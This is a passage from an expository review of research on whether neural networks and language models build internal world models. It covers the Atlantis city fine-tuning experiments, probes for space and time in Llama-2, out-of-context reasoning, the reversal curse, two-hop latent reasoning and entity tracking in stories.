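Multiplying the first two gives back z₂, because z₁ times itself is always 1. Tasks of degree 2 or 3 are equally simple in both codes, so they can't favour either. Othello has a version of this ambiguity. If z₁ is whose turn it is and z₂ and z₃ are the colours of two discs, the recoded variables are whose turn it is and whether each disc is "mine" or "yours". Zhang and colleagues expect such exact ties to be rare when there are more variables.

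They also prove that recovering the hidden variables can help with new tasks. Suppose that training covers only a limited range of these variables, and that a new task is much simpler in terms of them than in terms of the raw data. Under some further conditions, a network that has recovered the variables answers perfectly outside the training range, while the simplest direct solution fails. A representation of what is in an image should help with questions about objects, but it could make the brightness of one pixel harder to predict.

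The theorem's assumptions are strong. No network trains on infinitely many tasks, and training may not find the simplest solution. The data must also determine the hidden variables completely, which rules out a poker game with the opponents' cards face down. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network can learn scrambled variables if its architecture is unsuitable, meaning that different functions are simple for it. They argue that restricting variables to +1 and −1 loses nothing, because computers store everything as bits. But a distance is a complicated function of the binary digits of two coordinates, so Park's tasks are probably not simple in the theorem's sense. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) tries to weaken the assumptions by recovering only the variables that matter for a task.

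*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel) independently supports the general idea. It shows, by theory and experiment, that systems which solve many classification tasks optimally come to represent the underlying factors along nearly perpendicular directions.

None of this covers adding something new to a trained network, because the theorem describes the best solution for a fixed world. A city's number doesn't indicate its location, so even a network with a perfect map has to learn where each new city belongs.

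### Adding Atlantis

To test this, Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and called them Atlantis. The starting point was the model trained on all seven tasks, which had never seen these cities. Park then fine-tuned copies of it, each on a mixture of three kinds of data:

- 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city.
- 20,000 questions from the original training data, so that the model wouldn't forget what it knew.
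- 256 questions from each of the seven tasks, without Atlantis cities, to keep the model ready to answer all of them.

Atlantis appeared only in examples of the chosen task. If a model fine-tuned on angles could also give the distance from an Atlantis city to Lisbon, it must have learned something about the city's location that it could use in the distance task.

The tasks have different units, so Park converted the results to a common scale. On this scale, 0 means no improvement on Atlantis questions and 1 means that the model does as well as on ordinary cities. For the three tasks with categories as answers, the score is the share of the gap in accuracy that fine-tuning closed. For the four tasks with numerical answers, it is

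log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities).

Suppose the error falls from 1,000 to 100, and the error for ordinary cities is 10. The score is then log 10 / log 100, or 0.5, even though about 91% of the excess error is gone. Each tenfold reduction in error raises the score by the same amount.

The results, averaged over four runs, depended heavily on the task. A model that learned the Atlantis cities through angles improved substantially on all the other tasks, while one that learned them through distances could use them only for distances. If learning new cities through a task helped the model on other tasks, performance on that task tended to improve little when the model learned the cities through a different one, although this pattern was noisy.

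Distances provide enough information to locate the Atlantis cities. Distances to three known cities that don't lie on a line fix a point on a flat map, and each Atlantis city appeared in about 1,000 questions or more. The location of Atlantis also poses no problem, because when Park included Atlantis in the original training, a probe located its cities as accurately as any others.

Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks. Models fine-tuned on pairs that included distance often did worse on a task than the better of the two models fine-tuned on just one task from the pair, even though both sets of answers gave correct information about the new cities and described the same map.

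### Where the new cities went

Park then trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The probe placed them fairly well in models fine-tuned on task pairs without distance, but its errors were nearly ten times as large in models whose pair included distance. Those models apparently did not put the new cities on the same map as the old ones.

Park proposes that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in "hidden spaces", parts of the hidden state that the usual probes don't detect. Training only reinforces changes that improve the distance answers. These could include moving a new city to its proper place on the shared map or changing features that only the distance calculation uses. If the second kind of change is easier to make, the model learns the right distances but can't use the new cities in other tasks. Every task can therefore use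 a shared map when the model answers questions, even if training on some tasks doesn't update it.

A model with about four times as many parameters showed the same harm from distance, so limited capacity is probably not the main cause. But Park did not identify the mechanism. A direct test would be to replace the model's internal representation of an Atlantis city with the one that matches its true position, then check whether the model succeeds at the other tasks.

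Park calls a task *divergent* if a model trained on it alone has low CKA similarity to models trained on other tasks. This similarity partly predicted how well new cities carried over from one task to another, which is surprising because it was measured between single-task models, while the fine-tuned model had learned all the tasks together. But the correlation is weak, and distance is the only divergent task in the experiment. There is good evidence that distance causes trouble here, but more examples are needed to show that low similarity reliably predicts such trouble. A general-purpose model has identified an unnamed city from its distances to others, but that was a real city it already knew.

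The choice of task also matters when teaching facts to larger language models. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues taught models the same facts through different tasks. The models retained 48% of the facts after question answering and fill-in-the-blank exercises, but only 17% after translation and 20% after converting text to a structured format.

A model may memorize a fact and still be unable to use it to answer other questions. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen and LLaMA models on biomedical and academic facts. A model might learn which gene is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that gene, then be asked which drug targets the gene expressed in the embryo. The models memorized at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of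 these two-step questions.

Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state for the name in the question from one layer to another, which adds no new information. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. This is an upper limit, because the researchers needed the right answers to choose the layers. But the improvement shows that some failures came from having the information at the wrong layer. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found a related limit. Transformers that had already learned to combine two facts could often use a new fact for the first step, but not for the second.

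Dai and colleagues also used their finding to change the training, making the state in a middle layer more like the one in a later layer where the fact was stored. This nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on the two-step questions without harming memorization. It isn't clear that this would help with Atlantis. The language models had usable information at the wrong layer, but Park's probes suggest that the distance task put the new cities in the wrong directions of the hidden state, and moving them to another layer might not fix that.

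## Real places and dates in general-purpose language models

Park's models learned where cities lie from questions about things such as distances and angles. A general-purpose language model learns about real cities from ordinary text, most of which contains no coordinates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world and a timeline of history inside such models.

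### Reading a map and a timeline

They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates. They dated historical figures by year of death; songs, films and books by release date, from 1950 to 2020; and New York Times headlines by publication date, from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the name's last token. The table gives R² on names the probe had not seen, at a layer 60% of the way through the network.

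| Names | Number | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

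Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer were barely more accurate than linear ones. Adding a request for the location or date to the prompt made almost no difference either, so the model seems to represent this information whether or not the task requires it.

The map is poor within a single city. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same in Los Angeles. Groups of locations with similar hidden states were scattered almost at random across the city, unless the model had first been tuned on locations.

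### Countries and centuries

A high R² doesn't require a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might only represent which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then compute

latitude ≈ Σ (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0),

and all the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested a predictor that was given only each place's true country and predicted the average coordinates of that country. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. Within countries, the latitudes decoded from Llama-2-7B correlated with the true ones at only 0.35. For year of death, knowing the century is enough for an R² of 1.00 after rounding, and the within-century correlation for Llama-2-7B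 was 0.12.

Gurnee and Tegmark had tried to rule out this explanation by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would score about 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right spot. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the probes did worse than always guessing the average location.

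The timeline held up better. Leaving a century out of the probe's training data raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, although the probe could still learn from the centuries on either side. With larger blocks of death years left out, R² for Llama-2-7B was still 0.19. The songs, films and books are better evidence of a fine-grained timeline because they span only 70 years, so the 70B model's R² of 0.885 can't come from sorting them by century. Barenholtz did not reanalyse that dataset.

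### What word statistics already contain

The main objection to calling this a world model is that the words around a name already indicate roughly where and when it belongs. Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors, which summarize which words each word tends to appear near. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and no network processes the name. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a name. Another, Wikipedia2Vec, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish two people or places with the same name. The table compares them on the names that have an article vector.

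| Vectors | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For dates, the article vectors almost match Llama-2-7B, but they have an advantage because the right person or place is already identified and the names come from the text they were trained on. For places, Llama-2-7B is clearly more precise, and even Pythia has half the median error of the article vectors, with about the same R². The language models therefore improve on this baseline, though Barenholtz notes that the improvement could come from a richer set of word associations. *Do Language Models Know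 the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that static vectors often predicted coordinates better than language models did, but it tested only small models, with at most 345 million parameters.

Some of the associations are easy to recognize. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those of western places are closer to the names of American universities. A map can also emerge from a simple rule about which names appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) assumes that the association between two US states falls with the distance d between them, measured roughly in degrees:

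association = 10 × exp(−d / 20)

The researchers made a table of this number for every pair of states and computed its eigenvectors, which capture the table's main patterns of variation. Neighbouring states have similar rows in the table, so they get similar values in the strongest patterns. A linear probe can combine those patterns into approximate coordinates, even though the table contains only associations.

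Text carries chronology in a similar way. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used models that turn a whole text into one vector. They subtracted the vectors of early State of the Union addresses from those of late ones, ranked the speeches along the resulting direction, and recovered much of their true order without training a probe. A model's representation of the present may also come from word statistics. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) measured the probability models assign to sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in" followed by a year, and to the same sentences with "is". The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the end of the training data, then dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that the models' choice of tense reflects which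 words and years occur together.

A map inherited from word statistics may not count as learned in Li and colleagues' sense, but a model could still use it to answer questions. Static vectors can't show whether it does, because that depends on how the network uses the information.

### Editing places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark offered only thin evidence that Llama-2 uses its map. They found single neurons whose activity tracks location or date. When they held one "time neuron" at different values while the 7B model completed a sentence about when a work was written, the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. They also switched off four neurons one at a time and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the next word in many of these passages was part of the name of a climate type, and for another, it was often "Europe".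 These neurons evidently affect the prediction of some words related to place and time. But the researchers did not move a city on the decoded map and check whether the model's answers changed to match.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer with two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that they pushed the hidden state for a city such as Tokyo away from its correct coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the country. The later paper objects to scoring such edits against the true answer. If a model relies on its map, moving a city should produce a particular wrong answer. It would be convincing if the model answered "Brazil" after Tokyo was moved there, whereas a drop in accuracy could come from general damage to the hidden state.

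The experiments on dates use this better design. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction for birth years and moved the hidden state along it. The model's answer for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, then changed to 1929, 1957 or 1968, depending on the size of the edit. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) tried to shift answers to specific release years for songs, films and books, and measured the probability of answers within two years of the target. Its success depended heavily on the target year.

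The represented date can therefore control the date a model states. But stating birth years is a familiar task, since ordinary text is full of them. To test a new use, researchers could edit the model's representation of Popper's birth year and then ask the model whether he was older than Einstein.

### Computing a distance from the map

A distance question shows how one could tell whether an answer comes from the map. Suppose that a probe puts Madrid at 46° N, 2° E and Warsaw at 50° N, 31° E. These readings are invented, but each is about 750 km from the true location, close to the median error for Llama-2-7B. With φ for latitude and λ for longitude, the distance over the Earth's surface is

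a = sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2)

distance = 2 × 6,371 km × arcsin √a

Here a = 0.0012 + 0.0280 = 0.0292, which gives about 2,190 km. The true distance is about 2,290 km. The errors mostly cancel because the probe placed both cities too far east. Errors of this size could change the distance by up to about 1,500 km. Such a map would be nearly useless for estimating the distance between Lyon and Marseille, which are about 280 km apart.

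Now suppose that someone asks the model for the distance between Madrid and Warsaw:

- If it answers 2,290 km, it has done better than the decoded map and probably used something else, such as a distance it had memorized.
- If it answers 2,190 km, that could be a coincidence. But if its answers shared the map's errors over many pairs of cities, this would be good evidence that it calculates from the map.
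- If it answers 230 km, it has done much worse than the map allows, so it has failed to use information that a probe can read.

Models do make errors as large as the last one. In one case from *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of geographic questions from around the world, a model underestimated the distance between two towns by a factor of about ten. Step-by-step reasoning rarely helped. Supplying the relevant geographic facts was not enough either, but supplying both the facts and computation tools raised accuracy on distance and direction questions to about 60%. Some of these failures therefore come from the calculation. A linear probe can read off coordinates, but computing a distance requires multiplying and taking roots, which the network has to learn separately.

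Models are often less accurate when they have to recall locations than when they can reason from locations in the prompt. In *Coordinates from Context* (2025), the average error was more than 140 km larger when models had to recall locations. Qwen 72B's average error was 36 km with locations supplied and about 300 km larger without them. These errors can't be compared with the probe errors for Llama-2 because both the models and the places differ.

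*Revealing economic facts* (2025) compares a probe's estimates with the same models' own answers, for economic statistics instead of locations. According to its subtitle, the models "know more than they say", but some of the probe's advantage may come from the correct answers it was trained on.

### Land or water

The essay *how does a blind model see the earth* asked many models directly whether points on the earth were on land or water, giving them one pair of coordinates at a time. The points were two degrees apart, so each model's answers formed a map of about 16,000 pixels. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, the map showed smooth blobs roughly where the continents are, and the maps from the best large models showed recognizable coastlines.

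Readers of the essay suspected that the models were relying on the many coordinates in Wikipedia. The author replied that a model which had only memorized places should produce spikes of land around cities, while the small models produced broad ovals. This suggests that the small models interpolate between coordinates in their training data. It doesn't show that they use the map Gurnee and Tegmark decoded, because the essay's prompts gave coordinates, while the probes were run on place names. A model could classify 40° N, 4° W as land without connecting it to Madrid. The author published only images, with no scores or probe results.

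A model may have seen the answers to questions about well-known places during training, since Wikipedia lists coordinates for many of them and travel sites list distances between large cities. Pairs of obscure places are a better test. The 39,585 places in the world dataset form about 783 million pairs, and the training text is very unlikely to include distances for more than a small fraction of them. But a model could still answer correctly for an unlisted pair by recalling the two places' coordinates and applying the distance formula, without using the decoded map.

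### Which event came first

Putting two events in order takes much less computation than finding a distance. If a linear readout gives the date as w · h + b, then event A came before event B exactly when

w · (h_A − h_B) < 0.

A model that had both dates available in this form would only need to subtract.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) took major events from Wikipedia's pages for individual years and asked models whether one had happened before another. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 were right about half the time, which is chance. The other models improved as the events lay further apart, but even at gaps of 30 or 100 years the largest improvement was 26%, for GPT-4. Yet the models were quite good at giving the year of a single event. These models are old, and current ones may well do much better. The result still shows that a model can be able to give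 the dates of two events and fail to compare them. Difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to explain the failure, because comparing two years is simple.

Wikipedia's year pages are almost certainly in the training data, so the models were trained on the dates, but usually not on comparisons between two arbitrary events.

Other work links the internal timeline to performance more loosely. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well linear probes could read the day, month and year of a date, and compared this with the models' accuracy on tasks such as date arithmetic. The link was generally strongest for the year, but better training could improve both without one causing the other. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) asked models for birth years and then fitted readouts to the same hidden states, but kept only the cases with correct answers.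 Wrong answers would have been more informative because they could show whether the readout makes the same errors.

### Invented rooms

Memorized answers are not a concern when the layouts are invented. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model descriptions such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly. The researchers then changed the hidden state by adding the direction for a different relation, and asked the model where the object was.

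The answer matched the edit in 74.3% of cases. Edits towards "above", "below" and "left" always worked, while those towards "right" worked 79% of the time, "in front" 62% and "behind" 5%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens.

That explanation points to a weakness in the test. They made the edit at the last token, just before the model answered, and scored it by the word the model produced. The edit might have made the word "above" more likely without moving the cup in any internal layout. Asking about a third object, whose position depends on the cup's, would help show whether the edit moved the cup or only changed the word.

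### An invented city

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a city, a square 100 km across with 1,024 named places. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, on sentences giving the distance and bearing from one place to another. The model never saw coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, its distance estimates for the remaining pairs were off by an average of 0.11%. A nonlinear probe estimated the locations of places it had not been trained on with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the model was trained on these sentences. A linear probe was off by 5 km.

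The researchers then fine-tuned the model to answer a new question, whether a place lies inside a given circle or triangle. It answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. Accuracy was just as high for places that had never appeared in the fine-tuning descriptions of areas, so the model must have used what it had learned about their locations from distances and bearings. In Park's experiment, by contrast, a model that learned new cities through distances alone could use them only for distances. Training on bearings, practice on the new question, or both may explain the difference. The triangles are a stronger test than the circles, because checking whether a place is inside a circle only requires comparing a distance with the radius, which is close to the original task.

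The model's knowledge of the city was less useful for navigation. Xia and colleagues trained the model on shortest routes, then forced it onto a different road at one step. Its next choice was a valid road only 12% of the time, and it ended up an average of 27 km from its destination. The taxi models trained on shortest paths also failed after detours.

One variant weakens the case that the model uses the decodable map to answer questions. Xia and colleagues trained another copy on questions and answers, with only the answers counting towards the training objective. This copy predicted unseen distances even more accurately, with an average error of 0.003%, but the probe's error in locating places rose from 1.2 km to 23 km. The researchers infer that a model doesn't need an orderly map in the hidden states of individual names to work out how two places relate. The locations might instead be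 in a form the probe couldn't read, or the model might work them out only after seeing both names. The researchers did not report how this copy did on circles and triangles. If it did as well as the first, the decodable map would seem unnecessary for the new question too.

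## Facts the training data never states: hidden cities and reversed questions

Xia and colleagues' model learned an invented city from distances and bearings, but it needed practice on circles and triangles before it could answer questions about them. In a stricter test, the model gets no practice. Its training data imply a fact without stating it, and researchers then ask for that fact directly. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls it out-of-context reasoning when a model works out the fact without any of the reasoning appearing in its prompt or answer. Models can do this on some questions that look hard, but they fail almost completely on others that look trivial.

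### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as City 50337. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to state the distance and compass direction between each coded city and 500 known ones. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify a city from its neighbours. The researchers also added an error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result, so it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorized. The model saw about 5,000 examples per coded city, and none of them gave its real name.

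The fine-tuned models predicted distances to other faraway cities with a typical error of 283 km. When asked which city a code stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that ignored the code could score only about 20%, based on how often the models gave that name whichever code the question contained. Although no training example had mentioned food, the models also gave 57% probability to the right local food in a list of five, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries.

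The models were told in the prompt that each code stood for a real city, which helped somewhat. They also tended to answer with famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The models may therefore be choosing the best-known city that roughly fits the distances, which is easier than locating a point on a map.

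The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, and it did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models are therefore unlikely to work out the city by recalling examples when asked. More likely, fine-tuning itself connects the code to the city. A model that can already estimate distances from Paris could improve thousands of answers at once by representing "City 50337" much as it represents "Paris". It could then also use everything else it has learned about Paris. Park's small model had no existing representation of the Atlantis cities to use in this way. This explanation is a conjecture, because Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service and couldn't examine its hidden states. They also couldn't check whether the answers depend on a map like the one Gurnee and Tegmark decoded.

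### Functions and coins

Treutlein and colleagues ran four other tasks, three of which help to show where this ability stops:

- **Functions.** The models saw only inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names. They could write down most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When they had to apply one function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.
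- **Coins.** Each example gave the result of one flip. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one at 80%, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. Every model favoured the answer 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.
- **Unnamed functions.** Each example used one of two hidden functions, with no name to indicate which. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they were poor at picking out the two functions from a list, though still better than the baseline.

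The coin result shows that a model's probabilities can contain information that its top answer doesn't. The results for unnamed functions suggest that a name helps, perhaps because the model can attach the inferred fact to the name and the questioner can use the name to ask for that fact. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a much simpler inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, always with the name and the description in the same order. The table gives the model's accuracy on new phrasings.

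| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

For facts that began with the name, the researchers also checked the probability the model gave to the right name when prompted with the description. It was no higher than for a random name, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge like that found with the coins. Using larger models, adding more phrasings and including other facts in both orders did not help.

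When the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples, the same GPT-3 models, at every size, reversed at least 96% of the statements. They could therefore reverse a fact given in the prompt, but not one stored in their weights.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't check how often GPT-4's training text stated each fact in each order.

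### Why a stored fact works in one direction

Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this adds information about B to the model's representation of A but doesn't change its representation of B, because the update doesn't depend on having to predict A from B later. They also cite evidence that transformers store facts as key-value pairs.

A simplified layer shows why such a pair works in only one direction. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 for A and B, and suppose that the layer stores the fact by adding the matrix baᵀ to its weights. What it retrieves depends on which vector comes in:

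from A: (baᵀ)a = b(a · a) = b

from B: (baᵀ)b = b(a · b) ≈ 0

The second result is close to zero because the vectors of two unrelated things are nearly perpendicular. To get from B back to A, the layer would need a second entry, abᵀ, and nothing in training on "A is B" favors adding one.

Changes to the training objective support this account. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, whose training objective differs from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained to avoid the curse still seem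 to store the two directions as separate entries. The models succeeded only when they had to predict A itself during training.

Treutlein and colleagues' models could invert functions, giving x from f(x) after seeing only the opposite order. The researchers' explanation is that the models already knew how to invert simple functions. Once a model has identified the function as x + 14, it can subtract 14 without looking up a stored pair, whereas no calculation leads from *Abyssal Melodies* to Uriah Hawthorne.

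In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) see the reversal curse as part of a wider weakness. They compare it with experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. They argue that language models mostly learn what the current task calls for and use it only when a later prompt gives a suitable cue. Many of the failures shrank when the researchers put the relevant training text back into the prompt, but they used an oracle to choose that text, and a real system would have to find it.

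### Combining two stored facts

A question can also require combining two facts the model learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models, which included GPT-4o, could recall the separate facts but did no better than chance on the combined question when they had to answer immediately. They did well when they could write down the spouse's name first.

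One possible reason is that a transformer goes through its layers only once for each token. If it looks up spouses in a later layer than birthplaces, it finds Hay too late to look up Hay's birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would still be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into earlier layers than the second ones, and the models still failed.

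They suspect instead that the model represents Hay in one way as an answer and in another as the start of a lookup. In the simplified layer, let b_out be the vector that the first lookup produces, and let c stand for Showing. If the second fact is stored as c(b_in)ᵀ, the second lookup gives

c(b_in · b_out),

which is close to zero if the two vectors for Hay are nearly perpendicular. Writing the name solves this problem, because the model then reads "Hay" as an input.

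Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested networks that build in this conversion by running the input through their layers twice and passing the intermediate name to the second round in the form of an input token. When trained to predict only the answers, two of three versions were almost perfect on questions that a standard transformer almost always got wrong. But when trained to predict every token, as language models are, the networks became more accurate and then less accurate, even though they could still recall both facts. A suitable format is therefore not enough to make the skill last.

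Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly, and it couldn't have memorized the answers because the people were fictional. Accuracy also rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When they shared a training document, though, the model may simply have learned to associate the person in the question with the answer.

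Some of the apparent skill at combining facts may apply only to people for whom the training text already combined some facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text about 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but about 1% of questions that combined two. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on held-out questions about those people to as much as 76% in GPT-2. Accuracy for the other people stayed at 1% to 2%, so the models hadn't learned a general way to combine facts.

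### Newer models and written reasoning

Large models have become much better at combining facts from their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, and always guessing the most likely answer would score below 5%.

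| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the two newer models, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-step and 18% of three-step questions right. The numbers are unrelated to the problem, so the benefit must come from the extra computation they allow. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and counted any answer that still showed reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some reasoning remained hidden. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

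However, models still often fail to combine facts they know. In *Omanic* (2026), models answering directly got only about 60% of questions right even when they knew every separate fact. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% on a very simple two-step question about birth years, though all the models could answer the one-step version.

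The reversal curse has also become milder. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning before answering cut this gap from 9 points to 2. But a fact on Wikipedia may well appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so these results don't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

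In multiple-choice questions, the reversed form was no harder. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But a model that stored the association in only one direction could produce the same result. If "Uriah Hawthorne" is among the options, the model can recall what he composed and compare that with the question. Written reasoning could help similarly, since the model can propose names and check each one.

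Reasoning also helps models recall ordinary single facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes this partly to the additional computation and partly to the model generating related facts that help it recall the answer. But a model that invents a false fact while reasoning is more likely to give a false answer.

### What separates the successes from the failures

To identify a hidden city, the model had to connect it to a city it already knew. Thousands of examples pointed to the same city, and making the connection improved the answers that training rewarded. But when the question reverses a fact about an invented composer, the model needs a link that training never rewards and that it can't get from general knowledge.

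The wording of the question matters because it determines where the lookup starts. "What is City 50337?" starts with the code, as many of the training questions did. If the one-way account is right, a model should find it much harder to go from Paris to the code without a list of options. Treutlein and colleagues did ask for the code, but only with all five codes listed, so the model could start from each one and check whether it led to Paris.

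Writing out intermediate steps changes the task, because the model can use each name it writes to look up another fact. A wrong immediate answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the facts it needs. A correct answer after several written steps shows that the facts were available, but not that the model had already combined them internally.

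## Characters and objects in a text: tracking who has what

If a chest in a story contains only a key, and someone picks up the key, the chest is now empty. A language model needs to work this out to continue the story sensibly, even if the text doesn't state it. Researchers call this skill entity tracking.

A model could answer questions about who has what in two ways. It could keep a running record of the whole scene that it could use for any question, or it could collect the relevant facts from the text only after a question is asked. In the second case, a probe might find no complete record of the scene even though the model can answer questions about it.

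### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked inside two small language models, T5 and BART, for a record of the current state of the objects in a text. They fine-tuned the models to continue two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts list the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The TextWorld texts come from an adventure game in which a player walks through rooms and handles objects such as keys and chests. The researchers then trained linear probes to read from the models' hidden states whether statements such as "the second beaker has 2 red" were true at the end of the text.

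| What the probe had to get right | Probe on T5 | Assuming nothing changed | Probe on untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beaker | 75.5% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| All seven beakers | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
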